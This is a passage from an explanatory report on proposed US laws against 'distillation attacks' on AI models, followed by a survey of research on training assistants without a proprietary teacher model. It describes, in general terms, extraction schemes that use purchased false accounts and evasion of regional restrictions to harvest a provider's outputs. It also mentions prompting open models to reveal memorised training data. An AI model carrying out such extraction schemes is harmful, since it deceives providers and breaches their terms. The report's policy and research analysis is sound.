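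The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on April 22, after moving the State Department's duties to Commerce. Huxiu wrote in July that the House had passed it, but seems to have confused the committee's vote with one by the full House. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for its passage on November 15. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

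### The Senate bill and the NIST bill

The Senate's version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), uses nearly the same definition but leaves officials less choice. Commerce would have to add attackers to the Entity List, including those found in the first assessment, and the President would have to impose sanctions or certify to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

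A third, gentler bill would rely on voluntary standards. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on October 22 that Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, were about to release the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop. This definition is the hardest question, and the bill would leave it to engineers at a standards agency, who can consult developers and revise their answer more easily than Congress can.

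| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act (S. 5252) | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the conduct | Set in the bill | Set in the bill, nearly identical | Left to NIST |
| Whom it targets | Foreign distillers and resellers | Foreign distillers and resellers | Entities tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and others NIST names |
| Entity List | Officials vote | Commerce must add them | No provision reported |
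| Sanctions | President may impose them | President must, unless he waives them | No provision reported |
| Last reported step | Committee approval, April 22 | Sent to the Senate Banking Committee, August 5 | Shared with the press before release, October 22 |

AI developers may also need legal protection to cooperate against distillation. Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law discourages them from doing so, and that the Frontier Model Forum, where some of them share information, has no start-up members. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) describes a bill that would give developers a legal defence when they cooperate in good faith against such threats.

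### Has the government blacklisted anyone?

As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Hansen was still urging such listings a month later, and no later listing was publicly known by early December.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying it had helped to modernise China's military rather than citing distillation. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu but not what they may buy from it, so developers can still download GLM or pay to use a hosted version as a teacher model. Sanctions under IEEPA would also stop Americans from paying for a blocked company's hosted models.

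### Three cases under the definitions

H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act would clearly cover a laboratory in Shanghai that bought thousands of false accounts from a reseller in Singapore and trained a chatbot on Claude's answers. The laboratory would have evaded a geographic restriction, used false credentials and broken Anthropic's terms. The reseller would also be covered if it knew what it was selling. Proof would be difficult, because officials would have to infer purpose from much the same ambiguous signs that providers use.

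If a laboratory in Paris did the same work through one account, in its own name, and paid in full, it would deceive nobody but would still break the competing-model clause. Both bills target any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, even outside China and Russia, so this laboratory could be placed on the same public list as the one in Shanghai.

A university in Boston that trains an open chat model on Claude's answers without permission would also fit the definition, which covers breaches of terms and has no exception for research. But the university is not foreign, so neither bill would let the government list or sanction it. The BLADE Act also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, which protects foreign students on campus. H.R. 8283, as introduced, does not define the term. A partner university abroad would have no such protection under either bill. If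 the provider's terms allow the project, it is not an attack.

A start-up that trains on a public dataset of model outputs is probably outside both bills, because it has opened no account, evaded no control and accepted no terms. The House text is clearer on this because its conditions concern "querying", and the start-up never queries the model. The BLADE Act refers to "extraction", which gives officials slightly more room to argue that a foreign company took part in an attack if it used a dataset that someone else had collected through false accounts. NIST could treat such cases differently in its standards, but these would be voluntary.

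### The case for a statute

Existing law is hard to enforce against foreign distillers. Providers who sue face the problems of jurisdiction and proof described earlier, and Huxiu notes that US authorities struggle to prosecute people abroad under the main anti-hacking law. The US government can restrict trade with foreign distillers through Entity List additions and sanctions without a judgment from a US court.

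Supporters also argue that distillation weakens the reward for innovation. Harrigan told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending, then overtake them if the US market faltered. He gave no source for those figures. Whitesides and Hansen add that a longer American lead gives developers more time to build safeguards, though this improves safety only if developers use the time that way.

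IAPS proposes that Congress go further by barring federal agencies from using models developed by targeted companies, and by declaring that companies identified as attackers have engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. The declaration would make another sanctions law available without the government having to prove that a model's answers contain a secret.

### The case against these bills

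Maldonado supports a statute but thinks H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and often change. Under the bill, a Canadian company that trained a spam filter on Grok's labels without permission would commit an extraction attack, because SpaceXSI bars training any AI system on Grok's output, but it would not if it used Claude's labels, because Anthropic allows such tools. SpaceXSI could also change the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms.

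Government action also protects the largest providers. American courts may decide that copyright law overrides competing-model clauses, but developers could use that defence only against contract claims under state law, not against a federal statute. The US government could therefore sanction a foreign developer for breaching a clause that a court might refuse to enforce against an American one. Johnson notes that critics also question the fairness of this protection, given the companies' own training data.

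Maldonado proposes a definition that covers only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, with explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. This definition seems better because it would still cover the laboratory in Shanghai but not the one in Paris, and would leave companies to deal with ordinary breaches of their own contracts.

Another weakness is that officials would probably rely on evidence from AI companies about their competitors. H.R. 8283 protects the companies' confidential information but does not require the government to publish its reasons. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list.

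Neither sanctions bill makes distillation a crime, and testing a model meets their definition only if the results help to develop another one. The Center for Data Innovation's warning that a badly drafted law could criminalise academic benchmarking therefore goes further than the current bills. The Congressional Budget Office expects H.R. 8283 to affect very few people and to cost $35 million through 2031, including five additional staff (Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026)). The greater risk for American researchers is indirect, as providers may tighten their checks on everyone or a later Congress may apply the same broad definition within the United States.

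### China, the EU and the UK

China has publicly responded with denials, including to the September advisory from US security agencies. An unofficial commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, stresses that distillation is a routine technique. Its headline describes the conduct with the slang phrase "薅羊毛" (plucking wool), which usually means taking advantage of freebies and discounts.

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have proposed a similar law. The EU's nearest measure is in the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary asks about synthetic data and the models that generated it, so a developer that trained on another company's outputs would have to disclose this, though the rule does not forbid it. Britain has mostly contributed research, with its AI Security Institute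 testing how well leading American models carry out cyberattacks. Maldonado wants the UK, France, Japan and Canada to agree common rules with the US, because distillers can send their requests through almost any country.

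## How good a model can be without a proprietary teacher

A developer who can't use a proprietary teacher because of cost, privacy or the provider's terms has to get instruction data from people, existing documents or models they can run themselves. How much worse the resulting model is depends largely on what it learned in pretraining. Researchers at Berkeley showed this in 2023, when many people thought open models could catch up with ChatGPT just by training on its answers.

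### The False Promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. The rest was ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and from chatbots on Discord, so the group did not need to use OpenAI's API.

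About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests with fixed answers gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31%, and training on the broad imitation data lowered both LLaMA models' scores.

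| Student | Before training | Broad ChatGPT data | Data aimed at this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, the group took ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. The 13-billion-weight student then closed 64% of the gap to its teacher. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format, because the test requires short exact answers, which ChatGPT's conversational style does not produce. The same mismatch could explain part of the drop in the middle column.

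The students quickly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after training on the most data. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, tidy answer for a correct one.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Switching to a larger base model improved their results much more than adding imitation data did. They also predicted that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy the style of a rival's model.

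The students also learned from ChatGPT to write less toxic text. This weakens Anthropic's argument that distilled models lack their teacher's safety measures, although avoiding insults is a small part of those measures.

### What reasoning data changed

The imitation data of 2023 consisted mostly of finished answers. A student model trained on reasoning traces can also learn procedures, such as checking an approach and starting again. It can reuse these procedures on problems outside its training data, whereas a memorised fact helps only with questions about that fact.

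Results on tasks of this kind are much better than the 2023 study would suggest. In the SERA experiments, for example, training on coding trajectories closed 85% of the gap between the student and its open-weight teacher.

But this is still narrow imitation, which also worked in 2023. Later researchers had stronger base models and chose skills such as mathematics and programming, where knowing a procedure matters more than knowing many facts. The original finding still applies to developers who want a small model to know as much as a large one.

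### Data written by people

The simplest alternative to a teacher model is to have people write the training data. Databricks employees wrote the 15,011 examples in Dolly, and volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets and scored every version on six tests. They also trained it on a combination of the best human-made sets, with and without three sets containing answers from OpenAI's models.

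| Training data | School maths | Coding | Open-ended requests | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Human mixture plus OpenAI data | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

Dolly did slightly better than Alpaca with fewer than a third as many examples. The group gained 6 points on average by adding the proprietary answers, as the last two rows show. Coding and open-ended requests account for about nine-tenths of that gain, and the human mixture was slightly ahead on factual knowledge and on questions in other languages.

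The open-ended score calls for some caution because GPT-4 was the judge and its preferences closely followed the number of different words in an answer, which gave long answers an advantage. The larger mixture also contained about twice as many examples, which may have helped regardless of who wrote them.

Human data has also become hard to justify on price. In the *Human or Synthetic?* experiments, generated examples cost less than a hundredth as much as human ones.

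### Combining small open-weight teachers

Self-Instruct worked with the very large GPT-3 but works poorly with smaller models. *Ensemble-Instruct* (Lee, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) tested it with Falcon, an open-weight model with 40 billion weights. A small student model trained on Falcon's data scored 25.6 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 34.4 when trained on the original GPT-3 data.

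They changed the procedure in two ways. First, they made the prompts simpler by separating the 175 seed tasks into 125 that need an input, such as a paragraph to summarise, and 50 that don't. Second, they had several models answer each request:

1. One model writes the instruction, any input and a first answer.
2. Two other models, both already trained to follow instructions, answer the same request.
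3. A script measures the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between each pair of answers. If any pair has almost nothing in common, it throws the example away.
4. Otherwise it keeps an answer from the pair that agrees most.

In one example, the first model was asked for the largest number in a list and copied out part of the list instead, and the vote replaced this with the right answer, 50. One of the researchers checked 140 finished examples and found 71% good and 21% bad.

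The small student scored 38.3 after training on 18,218 of these examples and 33.4 after training on Alpaca's roughly 52,000. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 46.8, well above the 39.9 of the GPT-3 model trained on its own data.

These scores probably make the method look better than it is. Some of the answering models had already trained on data from the collection the test tasks came from, and two of them scored above 70 on the test without further training. On a separate set of 252 everyday requests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.1 with the new data and 20.6 or 21.6 with plain Self-Instruct data from small models. The method makes small teachers usable, but ordinary users may see little improvement.

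### Drawing instructions from existing text

A developer with a large collection of documents can turn them into training examples without a strong teacher, because the text already contains the content. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (Nayak, Nan and colleagues, 2024) describes Bonito, an open-weight model built to do this with private documents in mind.

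Researchers converted 38 existing datasets, in which each task comes with a passage, into 1.65 million training examples. The input was the passage and the type of task, such as a yes-or-no question, and the output was the complete task with its answer. After fine-tuning on these examples, Mistral-7B could write a new task about any passage it was given.

Nayak and colleagues tested Bonito on seven collections of documents, including medical abstracts, privacy policies and contracts. Mistral-7B's average F1 score, which measures how well answers match the correct ones, rose from 27.6 out of 100 to 66.7 after training on Bonito's tasks. Further pretraining on the same documents instead raised it only to 32.0.

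Most of that improvement came from learning the type of task. Mistral-7B scored 67.5 after training on general examples of the same kinds of task, without seeing the specialist documents. Further training on Bonito's tasks added 0.9 points, and using a version of Bonito specialised in those kinds of task added 2.5. The tests also give the model the relevant passage with each question, so a hospital could expect this method to produce a model that answers questions about its guidelines well when given the right page, but not from memory.

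*REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used web pages to create training data for a general assistant. Simple rules selected pages that were long enough, had several paragraphs beginning with a verb such as "Avoid", and contained few uses of "I" and few signs of advertising. One small model, trained on 3,000 human examples to produce the question from the answer, wrote a request for each page. Another rewrote the page as a direct answer, dropping anything irrelevant. For example, a chatty article about summer travel became a numbered list of safety tips.

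LLaMA 7B trained on 32,000 of these examples plus the 3,000 human ones beat text-davinci-003 in 65.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Trained on the human examples alone, it won 61.7%. The difference is about 30 of the 805 test requests, a modest gain for the extra work. The method also relies on proprietary text, because ChatGPT wrote the 4,000 examples used to train the second model to rewrite pages.

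### Written principles instead of a teacher

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, turned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model into an assistant called Dromedary without using a stronger model. They wrote fewer than 300 lines of guidance to do it.

LLaMA first generated its own requests with a version of Self-Instruct that also prompted it for awkward ones, such as questions about future events. It then answered them using a prompt with 16 rules and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who is president in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and names the rules about candour and dated knowledge before replying.

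Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers alone, without the rules or the notes, so that it would behave the same way without the long prompt. The resulting model's replies were too brief, so they prompted it to write at length and trained on those longer answers. This made its replies more useful but lowered its scores on several multiple-choice tests.

With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary did better than Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna. But its data seems to be of limited use for training smaller models. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on 40,000 Dromedary examples, it won only 18.5% of its comparisons, against 61.7% when trained on 3,000 human examples.

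### Prompting a model with an empty request

By 2024 developers could download models that already followed instructions well, and *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to get training data from them. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Xu and colleagues sent Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request and stopped. They then sent that request back in the normal way and kept the reply.

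The method needs no seed tasks or prompt engineering. Generating three million conversations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost about $360 in rented GPU time, and generating one million with the 70-billion-parameter version cost about $1,100.

To test the data, they fine-tuned the base Llama-3-8B model on it and on several public datasets. The chat column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the student's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

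| Training data | Conversations | Chat win rate (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of public datasets | 1 million | 12.9 | 67.0 |
| Magpie, from Llama-3-70B | 300,000 | 25.1 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own training of Llama-3-8B | Over 10 million | 22.9 | 71.7 |

Training on Magpie's data produced much better chat performance than training on the real ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT and WildChat, and slightly better performance than Meta's own training. It was no better for mathematics, because few of the generated requests involved reasoning. Adding 150,000 examples in mathematics, coding and reasoning, generated by the same method, raised the maths score to 63.1.

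The teacher and student here belong to the same model family, which may make imitation easier. But Xu and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on the Magpie data, and most of them beat Alibaba's own tuned versions. The experiment shows that this is technically possible, but a careful company couldn't have done it, because Meta's licence at the time forbade using Llama 3's answers to improve other language models.

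### The same student with two teachers

The cleanest way to measure what a proprietary teacher adds is to train the same student model twice, changing only the source of the data. Few researchers have done this. The scores below can be compared only within a row.

| Student | Proprietary teacher | Open-weight teacher | Score with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B | 16.2 and 18.0 on long answers |
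| Gemma-7B (2026) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3-70B | Typically within 1–2% |
| Qwen 3-32B (2026) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GLM-4.5-Air | 30.0 and 38.5 on coding |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 and 64.7 on security repairs |

The first row comes from *David against Goliath*, by Wang and colleagues, in which each teacher wrote requests for the same 13,500 passages. The open-weight teacher had learned to write requests from only 175 human examples. It did better on a test of long answers and slightly worse on one of mostly short answers. Keeping whichever of several candidate requests made the passage most predictable raised the long-answer score further, to 21.0. In this method the passage serves as the answer, so the teacher needs to supply little knowledge.

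*Probing to Refine* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of proprietary and open-weight teachers for reasoning. Its training method combines distillation with reinforcement learning. With Llama-3-70B as the teacher instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the method still improved Gemma-7B by an average of 18.5% over its untrained score. Gemini was a slightly better teacher on some of the harder tasks.

The last two rows come from the SERA and CyberForge experiments described earlier. SERA's open-weight teacher was newer than the proprietary one, which may explain part of the open-weight teacher's lead. The security repairs in CyberForge are the clearest case for paying for a proprietary teacher, at least when the student is large.

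A stronger teacher can be a worse one. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral built its small models by distilling larger ones. During pretraining, a student learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but in later training the more capable Medium 3.1 was the better teacher. This fits the other results, in which a strong teacher matters most once the student is good enough to benefit from it.

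None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026 as the teacher, and their largest student has 32 billion weights. They suggest that a small or medium-sized model loses little without a proprietary teacher, but they don't show how much a frontier developer would lose.

### How much the leading open-weight models owe to distillation

That second question is now politically important because of the accusations against Chinese laboratories. The most specific evidence that distillation helps is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, in which a student trained on full reasoning traces did better than one trained on summaries. But both students learned from Claude, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with a good open-weight teacher. A laboratory that lost access to Claude would still have such teachers, including its own earlier models.

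Nathan Lambert believes that public research shows little effect from distilling proprietary models. The comparisons above mostly support this view, except on security repairs. But public research may be unreliable here. Academic groups have small budgets and train small student models, and the laboratories that could run the decisive experiment have reasons not to publish the results.

If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint would come to 16 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 2 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 2, but more than all of OpenThoughts 3. DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, would come to only 150 million tokens, the size of the largest dataset in the False Promise study. Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges would come to 151 billion tokens.

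By this estimate, DeepSeek collected far too little data to explain its models' general ability, while Alibaba could have built a very large fine-tuning set. Token counts understate the effect of some uses, such as when DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. A grade takes only a few tokens but can guide reinforcement learning on text that the student model wrote itself.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is close to a natural experiment in training models without a proprietary teacher. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil competitors' models. By August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation, and models from several smaller Chinese companies that it had accused had overtaken ByteDance's.

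ByteDance is the larger company, so its falling behind is some evidence that the ban held it back. But the evidence is weak, because the companies differ in their staff, methods and goals, and DeepSeek gained its reputation despite the small number of exchanges attributed to it. Outsiders also can't check how strictly ByteDance followed the ban.

Distillation probably saves a laboratory time and improves its models at specific skills such as agentic coding. The claim by two US House committees that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation goes further than the published evidence.

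### Open-weight teachers that were themselves distilled

Data from an open-weight teacher can still carry proprietary influence. If Anthropic's allegations are true, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models were trained on Claude's outputs, and data generated with them passes on some of what they learned. Even a laboratory that never distils a rival's model may pretrain on web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

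Such a chain may pass on training data as well as writing style. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that a teacher able to recite its training data will expose any student to pieces of it. Magpie may depend on the same tendency, since Xu and colleagues suspect that the requests Llama 3 invents reflect a memory of Meta's private instruction data. How much of that data survives a second round of distillation is unknown.

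Sometimes a proprietary model's owner allows other developers to learn from it through another model. Mistral used Medium 3.1, whose weights it had not published, to train the Ministral models, which it then released for anyone to download. A developer who uses Ministral as a teacher learns indirectly from Medium, with Mistral's agreement.

If an open-weight teacher was itself trained on a proprietary model's outputs without permission, this does not put a developer who uses it in breach of its licence. But the developer can't honestly advertise the resulting data as untouched by proprietary models, and can say only which models they ran themselves.

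Some projects, such as Agaram and SERA, name their teachers, which makes the chain easier to follow. It can't be fully traced beyond those teachers, though, because the companies behind Gemma and GLM don't publish everything that went into those models.

A developer who needs a stricter guarantee would have to use human writers, or models pretrained before ChatGPT's answers spread across the web. LLaMA, the model behind Dromedary, comes close to that, but it is several generations old. Meeting the strictest standard of provenance therefore reduces quality far more than switching to a current open-weight teacher does.
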